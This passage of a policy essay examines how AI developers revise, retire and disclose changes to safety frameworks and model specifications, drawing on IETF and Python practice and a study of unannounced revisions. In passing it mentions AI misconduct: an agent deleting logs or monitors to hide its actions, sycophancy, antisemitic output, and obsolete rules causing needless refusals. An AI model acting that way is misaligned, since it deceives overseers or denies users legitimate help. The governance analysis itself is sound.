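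Because the IETF archives its mailing lists, opponents could count the responses themselves and an official could challenge the chairs within hours. An AI developer could get much of this benefit by publishing the objections to each loosening of its specification, along with its answers, after removing hazardous details. Open participation is harder to copy because campaigns that recruit commenters can overwhelm a small team. A developer should accept comments from anyone but announce beforehand how it will weigh them, so that it can't decide whose opinion counts after seeing what they said.

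### Evaluators inside the companies

AI developers have recently begun to give outsiders more access to their internal work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

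OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators could answer questions that outsiders can't. With access to Anthropic's security records, for example, an evaluator might have found out whether the company met the old wording of its ASL-3 security standard when it narrowed that wording in May 2025. Evaluators who can test a model themselves also reduce the risk of repeating NIST's mistake.

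But neither arrangement gives an evaluator the power to block a revision. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but METR can only report and cannot order changes as bank regulators can. METR has no part in amending the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI still decides for itself what goes into the Model Spec.

A critical report can still embarrass a developer into dropping a loosening if it comes out in time. If OpenAI gets the report delayed, or if Anthropic publishes a new version on the day it takes effect, the public may not read the criticism until the old constraint is gone. Both companies could fix this and keep control of their specifications by showing evaluators every proposed loosening at least 30 days before it takes effect and letting them publish objections during that period without delay. A developer that wanted a stronger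 check could give an evaluator the veto that an outside body would hold under a tiered approval rule, but it would also have to promise not to cut off the evaluator's access or funding for using it.

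## Retiring a constraint that is no longer needed

When the IETF retires an old encryption method, internet connections become safer because a weak option is gone. Internet engineers therefore have good reason to make deprecation routine, announcing each withdrawal and carrying it out after a notice period. Retiring an AI constraint, however, usually removes a protection, so an AI developer that copied this routine would make its constraints easier to lose.

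Companies with old equipment want the IETF to wait before banning a weak cipher, since a ban may force them to replace that equipment, whereas an AI developer is more likely to retire its own constraints too early. But deleting an old exemption from a safety rule makes the rule stricter, so a developer can do that as readily as the IETF bans a weak cipher.

### How the IETF retires weak encryption

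SSL 3.0 was an early protocol for encrypting web traffic. TLS 1.0 replaced it in 1999, but many programs kept accepting SSL 3.0 because not every system had the newer versions, as Barnes, Thomson and colleagues explain in *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (2015). In October 2014, Google researchers published an attack called POODLE, in which someone interfering with a connection makes both ends fall back to SSL 3.0 and then decrypts parts of the traffic. Even up-to-date software was vulnerable if it still accepted SSL 3.0.

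The IETF was also slow to ban RC4, a cipher that many servers preferred. Cryptographers published weaknesses in it in 2001, and by 2013 an attacker could recover a repeatedly encrypted message after about 67 million sessions. *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015) described this attack as close to practical and banned the cipher. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) banned two versions of TLS that the IETF had replaced in 2008.

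| Method | Early reason to stop using it | IETF ban | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 3.0 (1996) | TLS 1.0 replaced it in 1999 | June 2015 | 16 years, but only 8 months after POODLE |
| RC4 | Cryptographers published weaknesses in 2001 | February 2015 | More than 13 years |
| TLS 1.0 (1999) and 1.1 (2006) | TLS 1.2 replaced both in 2008 | March 2021 | More than 12 years |

Some delay was reasonable, because a ban cuts off anyone whose equipment can't use the newer method. Moriarty and Farrell acknowledge that complying with their ban will make some connections fail. But each year of waiting left a known weakness in use. By contrast, if an AI developer waits too long to retire a constraint, the protection only lasts longer than necessary.

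The IETF also moved the specifications of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 to Historic status, its label for documents that are obsolete or superseded. The label alone doesn't forbid using a protocol. The IETF published the SSL 3.0 specification as a Historic document in 2011, and programs went on using the protocol until the IETF banned it four years later. The IETF banned TLS 1.0 and 1.1 by changing SHOULD NOT to MUST NOT in its advice on using TLS.

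A developer could label a constraint as retired and keep it in the document under its identifier, with the date and reason for its retirement. Readers could then tell a deliberate retirement from an accidental deletion.

Moriarty and Farrell also had to amend more than 80 other RFCs that relied on the old versions. Before retiring a constraint, a developer similarly needs to find any safety case or other rule that assumes the constraint is still in force.

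### Notice periods in Python

Python's developers often remove features that are merely outdated, and they give long notice because removal can break working programs. Under Peterson's compatibility policy, *PEP 387* (2009), they must warn users for at least two yearly releases before removing a feature. Since January 2025 they have preferred five years, which covers the supported life of a release, according to the thread *Updating PEP 387 to prefer 5 year deprecations instead of 2 years*. The steering council can shorten the period in extreme cases, such as a dangerously insecure feature.

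When a new Python feature replaces an old one, Python's developers generally keep the old one until every supported version has the replacement. AI developers should adopt the same rule, because they often keep older models available alongside new ones. They shouldn't retire a constraint while any model still in use lacks the safeguard meant to replace it.

Python also has a milder status called soft deprecation, which means the developers advise against using a feature in new code but don't plan to remove it. An AI developer could do the same with a constraint it suspects is obsolete, leaving it in force while making sure that no new rule depends on it.

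When someone runs a program that uses a deprecated feature, Python normally issues a warning, which should say when the change is due and link to a page for comments. The developers then read the comments and, in the policy's words, "perhaps reconsider". Giving notice can reveal facts the developers didn't know. Heimes and Cannon (2019), in *PEP 594*, proposed removing 22 old modules from Python's standard library. They learned only after publishing the proposal that film companies relied heavily on one of them, `aifc`, which handles an audio format from 1988. They conceded that this might be a compelling reason to keep it, but Python's developers removed it in 2024. The developers deprecated another module, `optparse`, in 2011 but have kept it because too many programs use it.

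According to *SC accepted PEP 594*, Python's steering council wanted the deprecation warnings added to the documentation of older versions as well, so that more people would see them. Reaching everyone affected is harder with a safety constraint, because the people it protects, such as possible victims of a cyberattack, may never have heard of it, while the users it inconveniences know about it and will readily comment. A developer who gives notice that a constraint may be retired should therefore ask someone, such as an outside evaluator, to argue for the people who won't respond.

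Support for Python 2 ended five years later than planned. Python 3 came out in 2008, and the developers intended to stop supporting Python 2 in 2015. In 2014 they updated the release schedule, *PEP 373* (Peterson, 2008), moving the date to 2020 for users who couldn't yet switch. Support ended on 1 January 2020, though Waters (2020) reported in *Python 2 Officially Hits End of Life* that one last release, with fixes made before the deadline, was due that April.

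The 2015 date failed because it was a guess about when users would be ready. A developer that sets a date for retiring a constraint is also guessing, in this case about when the hazard will be gone, and if the hazard lasts longer than expected, the protection ends anyway. Setting a condition is safer because the constraint stays until someone shows that the condition has been met.

### Rules that nobody dares to change

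A rule can also stay in place because nobody has touched it for years. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) describes this problem in internet protocols. Designers leave room in a protocol for later additions. If no additions come, programmers write software that can't handle them, and connections fail when someone tries one. Engineers call this ossification. For example, some TLS software broke when new signature methods were added.

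One remedy, called "grease", is to send meaningless values at random through the unused parts of a protocol, so that software that can't handle them fails early and its makers fix it. Thomson and Pauly warn that this exercises only a small part of the protocol's machinery. Repairing a mechanism that has already ossified takes a lot of work. For example, some of the servers that look up internet addresses couldn't handle an extension, and other software worked around them by switching the extension off. Operators later removed the workaround on an agreed day, which took enormous coordination and left a few servers unreachable for most users.

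A safety constraint can remain in place after the people who wrote it have left the company and nobody remembers its purpose, because people are afraid to remove it. A lack of incidents doesn't show that the constraint is unnecessary, since the constraint may be what prevents them. In a yearly drill, staff could stage a case that should trigger the constraint and see whether anyone responds. If nobody does, the constraint has already stopped working, and the developer has to decide whether to repair it or retire it.

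Keeping an obsolete constraint also does harm. OpenAI says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. A rule no longer meets that standard once the hazard it addressed is gone. If a model received a million questions a week on a subject and an obsolete rule made it refuse 2% of them, it would turn away 20,000 harmless questions a week, and some of the people asking would take them to a model with weaker safeguards.

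### OpenAI's advice to show their work

OpenAI has retired some guidance because training made it unnecessary. The Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering difficult problems involving calculation. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which reinforces what succeeds as a model practises on problems. OpenAI removed outdated advice of this kind in August 2026.

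This was an easy case because the advice was never a safety constraint, and OpenAI could see that newer models solved such problems without it. That was a better reason for deletion than the one OpenAI gave in October, when it described "love humanity" as style guidance. But even this advice may have had two uses, since written working helps the model reach the right answer and lets the user check it. A model that reasons out of sight and prints only the result can still reach the right answer, but the user can't check the working. Before retiring a provision, a developer should list everything it does, including its unintended effects.

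The developer should also keep testing for the behaviour after deleting the rule, because a later model may not learn it. OpenAI publishes Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many statements in the Spec as possible. A suite built from the current text will lose a scenario when the statement it tests is deleted. OpenAI should keep the scenarios for retired provisions and run them on each new model.

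### A procedure for retirement

A developer can prepare for a constraint's retirement when it first writes the constraint. The procedure has six parts:

1. State every hazard that the constraint covers.
2. Set the condition for retirement in advance, before anyone has a product that the constraint is holding up.
3. Name the replacement safeguard, or show that the hazard no longer exists.
4. Run the constraint and the replacement together long enough to test the condition.
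5. Keep testing for the hazard after the constraint ends, and state what result would count as its return.
6. Keep a working way to reinstate the constraint quickly, and practise using it.

Retiring a constraint loosens the specification, so the final decision needs the same votes, notice and outside consent as any other loosening. One authorised person should be able to reinstate the constraint at once, as with any other tightening.

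For core constraints, the hardest part to write is the condition for retiring them. A developer can't wait to see how many catastrophes occur without the constraint, so it has to rely on evidence about the world, such as proof that another barrier would stop an attacker who had the model's help. Some core constraints may have no realistic condition for retirement, and the developer should say so in the specification.

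### A worked example

Suppose a developer adopts this invented rule for agents on 1 February 2027:

> **AGT-006.** An agent MUST get a person's approval before it deletes a file that it did not create.

The rule on deleting files mainly guards against an agent that misjudges which files are disposable and destroys work somebody needs. It also guards against an agent that deletes logs or monitoring software to hide what it has done. The developer expects to replace the rule one day with a recovery store that keeps deleted files for 30 days. The store would deal with most mistakes, but it wouldn't help if nobody noticed that a monitor had been deleted.

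The developer therefore sets a retirement condition only for ordinary files. Reviewers from outside the product team must check 3,000 randomly chosen deletions that agents have proposed and find none that would have destroyed needed work. They can't rely on how often users say no, because people who see approval requests all day tend to accept them without reading them.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
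| 1 March 2028 | The recovery store opens for every model still in use. The developer splits the rule into AGT-011 (ordinary files) and AGT-012 (logs and monitors), and announces that it hopes to retire AGT-011. Agents still have to ask. |
| 9 June 2028 | Reviewers find that an agent proposed to delete the only copy of a spreadsheet, having mistaken it for a backup. The developer fixes the cause and starts a new sample. |
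| 31 October 2028 | Reviewers finish checking 3,000 new cases and find no harmful deletions. |
| 1 November 2028 | Five of the seven members of the safety council approve the retirement, and 30 days' notice begins. |
| 1 December 2028 | The outside body hasn't used its veto, so AGT-011 becomes Historic. AGT-012 stays in force. |
| 8 June 2029 | Reviewers find a second harmful deletion within three months, following the release of a new model. The safety lead reinstates AGT-011 the same day. |

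The sample size is 3,000 because, if one proposed deletion in 1,000 were harmful, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample with no harmful deletions is therefore good evidence that the true rate is lower than one in 1,000.

In June 2028, the product team might argue that a single mistake was a fluke. But if the condition had allowed one mistake, a system with a mistake rate of one in 1,000 would have passed about 20% of the time. If the developer restarts the test after each failure, a system with a 5% chance of passing by luck each time has about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The developer should therefore have to fix an identified cause before each new attempt, and publish the number of attempts.

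After the retirement, reviewers check 500 deletions a month, and the rule returns if they find two harmful ones in any three months. If the true rate is one in 10,000, this will happen by chance in about 1% of three-month periods. If the rate has risen to one in 500, three months of checks have about an 80% chance of detecting it. A very small rise could go unnoticed for longer, which is one reason to keep the recovery store.

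The developer can reinstate AGT-011 in a day only if it kept the approval request in its software and switched it off. If it saved only the old text, it might have to retrain the model first. The developer should also switch the request on for a few hours twice a year to check that it still works, since a mechanism that nobody uses is likely to fail.

### Constraints that move to another document

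Sometimes a developer says, or could say, that it has moved a commitment rather than retired it. The reader then has to check whether the new location includes the whole commitment. Zhu traced eight relocated commitments, and the developers' own accounts clearly identified only two of the moves.

In another case, Anthropic moved its security-audit commitment to its Frontier Compliance Framework. Comparing the two texts part by part shows how much of the commitment carried over.

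| What Anthropic expected under version 2.2 | Nearest wording in the companion document | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validation of its threat models and risk assessments | "Third party risk assessments" | Unclear, since this phrase often means checks on a company's suppliers |
| An audit of a sample of its controls, to see whether they work | Controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" | Independent review remains, but the method has gone |
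| Periodic, broad testing by renowned outside attackers | "Penetration testing" | Testing remains, with no standard for the testers' skill or the breadth of the test |
| Plans to share the findings with management | Insights "are used to strengthen" security | The plan to report to management has gone |

Some of the changes were stricter. The companion adds exercises for responding to security incidents and programmes for reporting flaws. Its wording is also firmer, because Anthropic now states what it does, where it used to say that it would develop plans and expected them to include certain tests. Anthropic wrote the companion to comply with California's law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the remaining commitments may be easier to enforce. But a security team could meet the new wording with much less demanding tests, so a reviewer should classify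 the move as a loosening.

The timing is also hard to check. Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions of the companion, so Zhu could compare the old commitment only with the July 2026 text. The companion's changelog lists changes to thresholds, risk tiers and terminology, but none to its description of security testing. That suggests the description was already there in February, though outsiders can't confirm it.

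A developer that moves a constraint should keep the original in force until the new wording takes effect, then mark the original's identifier as moved and link it to the new location. Later changes to the constraint should need the same approval as before the move.

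## Publishing what changed

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy is more than 14,000 words long, but it does not link the policy's old security-audit commitments to the separate document that now contains their nearest equivalent. Readers who don't compare the old and new versions of a policy themselves learn only what the developer chooses to publish about the changes.

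### Four kinds of account

Zhu sorted 19 revisions by seven developers according to the account that came with each.

| Form | Who used it | What a reader can find | What a reader can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | Anthropic (five revisions) | Every edit to the text | Which edits matter, and whether they loosen or tighten |
| Itemised changelog | Anthropic (two), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft (one each) | The changes the author chose to list | Changes the author left out or described vaguely |
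| Narrative post | Google DeepMind (two), Anthropic and the South Korean company Naver (one each) | The main themes and the reasons for them | Most individual commitments |
| None | xAI (four) | Nothing, without comparing the texts | Any change at all |

A redline is the most complete record of what changed, but it leaves the reader with the most work. The redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy marks 15 edits. Six are editorial, and the other nine produce five material changes. Anthropic also published two prose summaries, but it never said whether two of the five material changes tightened or loosened the policy.

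Itemised changelogs are easier to read, though an item can give almost no information. Microsoft's 2026 changelog has six items for 21 material changes. One item, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", refers to discussing improvements every twelve months instead of every six. Anthropic's entry for version 3.3, which "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models", doesn't show whether the policy now requires more or less. The entry for version 3.2, which tightened the policy, is much clearer and lists each power that the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained.

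xAI published no account of any of its revisions that Zhu could find. Its revision of June 2026 contained 44 material changes, 24 of which loosened, removed or relocated existing commitments.

### How Zhu measured silent changes

Zhu's September 2026 study covers 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, including files that a developer replaced under the same label. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction.

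If so, the change counted as announced. It also counted if the account named a group of commitments and stated which way they had moved. A change was partly announced if the account named the commitment or its group but left out the direction or substance. It was silent if the account didn't identify even the group. With *M* for the number of material changes, *P* for those partly announced and *S* for those that were silent, Zhu defined two rates:

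strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*

Eight of the twelve pairs had an account to check. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partly announced and silent changes, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30% (118 of 392). For the partly announced changes, about a third of the total, readers could learn from the account roughly where to look but not what they would find.

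Perhaps the most serious unannounced change came in October 2024. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. In the corresponding passage of version 2.0, it instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" and let two executives approve interim measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. Version 2.2 still included a narrower promise to pause training, which Anthropic openly dropped in 2026.

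### OpenAI's revision worked by hand

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. Zhu traced 41 commitments from the first version. Nine did not materially change, OpenAI tightened two, and it loosened or removed the other thirty. It also added ten new commitments, for a total of 42 material changes.

OpenAI's changelog had twelve numbered items. In item 11, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. The changelog omitted the new footnote exempting most models derived from a less capable one, and the removal of the promise to keep enabling external research and government access. In all, OpenAI announced 18 changes, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10.

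strict rate = (10 + 14) / 42 = 24 / 42 = 57%

lenient rate = 10 / 42 = 24%

The strict rate depends on how generously one reads the changelog. If a second reader judged five of the 14 partly announced changes clear enough to count as announced, the strict rate would fall to 19 out of 42, or 45%.

OpenAI fully announced 6 of its 10 additions but only 11 of its 30 loosenings. The changelog would therefore have given readers too favourable an impression of the new framework.

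### Whether developers announce tightening more readily

The same pattern appears across the study. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments in all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) loosened, removed or relocated them. Where an account existed, 70% of these loosenings were silent by the strict measure, compared with 52% of tightenings.

On the lenient measure, however, the difference almost disappears, at 33% against 30%. Developers mention the subject of a change about equally often whether the change strengthens or weakens a commitment, but they are less likely to make the direction clear when it weakens one.

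Google also accounts for much of the gap. In its two accounts, Google fully announced 11 of its 17 tightenings and none of its 23 loosenings. Without Google, the strict figures would be 65% for loosenings and 59% for tightenings. The difference is in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, but some of those pairs contain only two or four tightenings. There is good evidence that Google's accounts were lopsided, but much weaker evidence that this is true of the whole industry.

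Zhu considers two explanations. One is Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, in which specialists see only their own part of an organisation's work and nobody sees the whole. People who write a changelog record the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments. This would explain why accounts have gaps, but not why the gaps favour the company. The other is that organisations tell outsiders more about what they have added than about what they have given up. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to conceal anything, since the people who write a changelog may simply be the ones who championed the new measures.

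The form of the account mattered less than one might expect. Narrative accounts had a strict rate of 70% and itemised ones 61%, but with only eight pairs that gap could easily be chance. Accounts with more items tended to have lower rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would mean a perfectly inverse order. But large revisions need more items than small ones, and when Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes, the correlation shrank to −0.13. The list therefore has to match the changes, and his data give little support to the idea that a longer one is enough.

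### How far to trust the figures

Only Zhu and versions of Claude classified the changes, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study. Zhu read the disputed cases, but he had also written the rules and believed the hypothesis.

The models agreed well on what had changed but less well on whether the developer had announced it. On a sample of fifty changes, two models scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu's announcement codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%.

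The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mainly because he moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate counts both groups, so it fell only from 67% to 64%. This makes the strict rate the better one to quote if only one figure from the study is used, with an explanation that it includes changes the developer mentioned vaguely.

Both rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. If a company rewrites a paragraph containing three commitments and describes the result in one vague line, that counts as three partly announced changes. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. He had no other industry to compare with, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

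### Reasons are not a list

Stelling and colleagues had already noticed the problem in two frameworks that changed during their study. For example, xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but by August the text said "we may notify". They concluded that, without changelogs and reasons for the changes, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening, and that this matters most when an edit is made close to an important release.

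They offered Anthropic's version 3.0 as a better example because the company explained at length why it had given up its unilateral promise to pause. But Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision, of which 58 were silent on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one.

These findings are compatible. Anthropic's explanation helps readers judge its decision about pausing, which was the largest change in the revision. But the previous policy required a full assessment once a model showed a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind its performance. The announcement described a new schedule for risk reports without mentioning that the revision had removed this trigger. Readers need a list of changes to find a removal like this, and the reasons for it to decide whether it was justified.

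### What the law requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification", and section 22757.12 doesn't require a list of changes, a redline or continued access to the old text.

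The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that removed a safeguard but said in its changelog that it had loosened nothing might break this rule. It would be harder to make a case against a company that left the change out.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its written requirements go further than California's. Signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works or they aren't following it. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". Signatories must also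 give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to the update within five business days of approving it.

The Code requires a developer to publish only a summary of its framework and updates, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can compare the full texts, but everyone else may have to rely on the summary.

Neither regime has been in force long enough to have much of a record. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the rules behind the Code were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that fines in California can reach $1 million per violation, but that it is unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework.

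The early signs in California aren't encouraging. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions Zhu checked from before the law took effect and 67% for the five from after, though eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect. If xAI published no justification for its June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes, it is difficult to see how the company met the 30-day duty, unless it considers none of those changes a material modification under the statute.

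New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add a second regulator but so far no stronger duty on revision. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same annual review and 30-day deadline for a justification as in California. Unlike California's law, the Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office may be able to specify what a justification has to contain.

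AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so it adds no legal duty to disclose revisions.

The state laws and the EU Code also concern safety frameworks, not behaviour specifications. OpenAI chooses to publish a changelog for its Model Spec and keep the text in a public repository.

### A duty to list every material change

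The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. A regulator can check a claim only if it is specific, and a change note like "refines our approach" could describe almost any edit.

Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. He thinks a redline would meet this requirement. That seems too generous, since his own test of a redline found two changes whose direction Anthropic hadn't stated. Developers should publish the list alongside a redline, so that readers can see which edits matter and check that the list is complete.

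Zhu acknowledges that companies could comply only in form, by burying a serious loosening among eighty trivial entries or labelling everything a clarification. The best defence is to require every entry to state whether the change loosens the specification, tightens it or does neither, because one counterexample can then refute a false label, just as it can refute a wrong version number. Listing loosenings first would also stop a company from hiding them at the end.

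Writing an entry for each change takes little work. If each entry took half an hour, Anthropic's 86 changes, the most extensive rewrite in the policy's history, would take 43 hours, or about one person's working week. Staff who classified each change before approving it would already have most of the information.

A harder problem is that the duty to list changes could discourage detailed commitments. A company that promises to "manage risks appropriately" will rarely have anything to list, while one that makes seventy precise promises has to account for each of them. The duty does discourage companies from replacing precise promises with vague ones, because they must list each replacement as a loosening. But it does nothing about a company whose first framework is already vague.

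That requires a separate rule about minimum content. California lists ten subjects that a framework must address but leaves the level of detail to the developer. In May 2026, a New York state senator introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would set minimum standards for frameworks. A duty to list changes would work better alongside such a law. Until one passes, regulators could publish the number of checkable commitments in each framework, so that a company that reports no changes because it made no commitments would not appear stable.

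California's legislature may soon be able to add the duty. In December 2026, the state's attorney general and a state senator introduced a further bill on AI risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). In Europe, Zhu points out, the AI Office already receives every update from signatories and could calculate the silent revision rate without any new law, though it would need staff to do so. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

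### Outside monitors

Outsiders can track changes without waiting for a law that requires developers to publish them. The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs a public log called AI Policy Watchtower, which records edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Zhu has also released his collection of frameworks, his classifications and the code for his results, so a developer that thinks he misread a change can point to the exact entry.

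Monitors are especially useful when a developer gives no sign that anything has changed. In March 2025, for example, Meta replaced the file containing version 1.1 of its framework without changing the version number. Only someone with a copy of the old file could have found that the new one no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones available.

But a monitor can compare only the texts it can get, so it can't check a framework that a company has sent to the AI Office and published only in summary. It usually has to guess why a company made an edit, and it depends on donors or volunteers. Developers shouldn't treat its work as a substitute for their own accounts of their changes, though they could help by announcing every upload and leaving old files in place.

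Developers can start from the template framework in METR (2025), which draws on the EU Code and includes a changelog section. The Code's requirement to explain "how and why" still allows vague entries, so a developer should also state whether each change tightens or loosens the constraints and give an example of its effect.

### A model changelog entry

One line is enough to report a change to a minor commitment. Microsoft could have written, "Loosened: we will discuss improvements at least every twelve months, instead of every six." A change to a constraint on severe risks needs a fuller entry, like the one below for the invented rule DEP-014. Under this rule, a Safety Council must act after three successful bypasses of a safeguard in 30 days. The developer has decided to count repeated uses of one trick as a single bypass.

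> DEP-014 has a looser threshold in version 2.0.0, which was published on 1 May 2027 and replaces version 1.0.0 on 31 May 2027. The threshold changes from "three successful bypasses of the same safeguard within 30 days" to "successful bypasses of the same safeguard by three different methods within 30 days". The council will no longer have to act if, for example, attackers use one method three times in a week. The old rule applied eight times in 2026. In six of those cases, every bypass used the same method, and engineers had blocked it before the council met. The main objection is that one method can do serious harm if nobody blocks it. In response, a new constraint, DEP-021, requires engineers to block any known method within 72 hours or suspend access. It takes effect on the same day and has its own entry below. The change affects no decisions, because no released model has had a successful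 bypass in the past 30 days. The council voted five to two in favour, and the outside body can veto the change until 31 May. Two reviewers from outside the team that proposed the change classified it as a loosening, and the redline marks it as edit 4.

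## Carrying a revised specification into the trained model

Staff can start following a revised safety framework on the day it takes effect, but a revised behaviour specification doesn't change how the model behaves until the developer retrains it or gives it new instructions.

### Why the model lags behind the text

Some of the gap between the Model Spec and the behaviour of OpenAI's models is deliberate, because the Spec is usually zero to three months ahead of the models. OpenAI also lists three unintended causes. Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, training can't cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in new situations.

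A model usually learns a rule through other material, which the developer must also update when the rule changes. In one set of experiments, Anthropic trained models on documents that included fictional stories and discussions of who Claude is, then on a few sample conversations. If a developer amends a rule but reuses stories written for the old one, the model will keep learning the old rule. *SpecAlign* (2026) describes a method for turning a written specification into training examples. The method improved compliance with all ten specifications tested, on three base models.

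Developers also run older models alongside newer ones. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's removal for August. According to OpenAI's release notes, neither decision affected the API, which other companies use to build products. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that outsiders don't know which version of the Spec OpenAI used to train a given model. A company running an older model therefore can't tell which rules that model learned.

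Older models are a bigger problem when the developer tightens a rule, because they may keep doing what the specification now forbids. If the rule is loosened, they are only stricter than necessary. After tightening a rule, the developer should add a filter or system message to older models, or withdraw them, and the changelog should list the models that follow the new rule.

A model's behaviour can also change without retraining. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at its "Extended" setting, and restored the old level in February. According to Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of xAI's Grok in July 2025 led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. Developers therefore need to test a model with the settings and system messages that users get.

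### When the text follows the model

OpenAI sometimes has good reason to close a gap by changing the Spec instead of the model. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. On 27 October, it extended the Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. The new text recorded an improvement that OpenAI had already begun to make.

One way to tell such an edit from one that merely excuses a model's failure is to ask whether the case for the edit would hold without any mention of the failure.

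*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found a rule that deserved to change by this test, because it was badly worded regardless of how models behaved. The Model Spec told models facing a dangerous situation to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Models that explained how to perform CPR broke the rule, although CPR can save a life.

The opposite case occurred in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Spec. The reasons for the Spec's advice against flattery hadn't changed, and OpenAI withdrew the update rather than soften that advice to match the model.

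A refusal to write about vaccines is harder to judge. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, report that five OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The Spec put no topic off limits, but it also called for factual accuracy, so OpenAI could reasonably decide to allow the refusal or to rule it out. The agreement among the five models is only weak evidence for allowing it, because the same company trained them and they may share the same fault.

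Published scores add to the pressure to change the specification. Chan warns that developers who have to demonstrate adherence may make rules vague or leave out the ones they expect models to break. Suppose a model follows each of nine rules 95% of the time and a tenth 45%, for an average of 90%. If the developer deletes the tenth rule, the average rises to 95%, though the model behaves as before. Anyone who proposes to change a rule that models often break should therefore have to publish the score on the old wording with the proposal.

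### How internet protocols drift

Internet engineers have often seen common practice override a written specification. Their traditional advice was to be strict about what a program sends and tolerant about what it accepts. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413; Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) explains how tolerance can turn a mistake into part of the protocol. For example, some widely used servers dropped a TLS connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty extension. Programmers had to put a non-empty extension last, even though the specification allowed extensions in any order.

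Sometimes a specification has to change to match how it is already being implemented. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which destinations they can reach. RFC 4271 required a router that received a malformed update to end the whole session, but many routers treated only the affected route as withdrawn. RFC 7606 later turned this practice into precise rules. The change was justified on its merits, because ending a session also discards all the valid routes learned through it.

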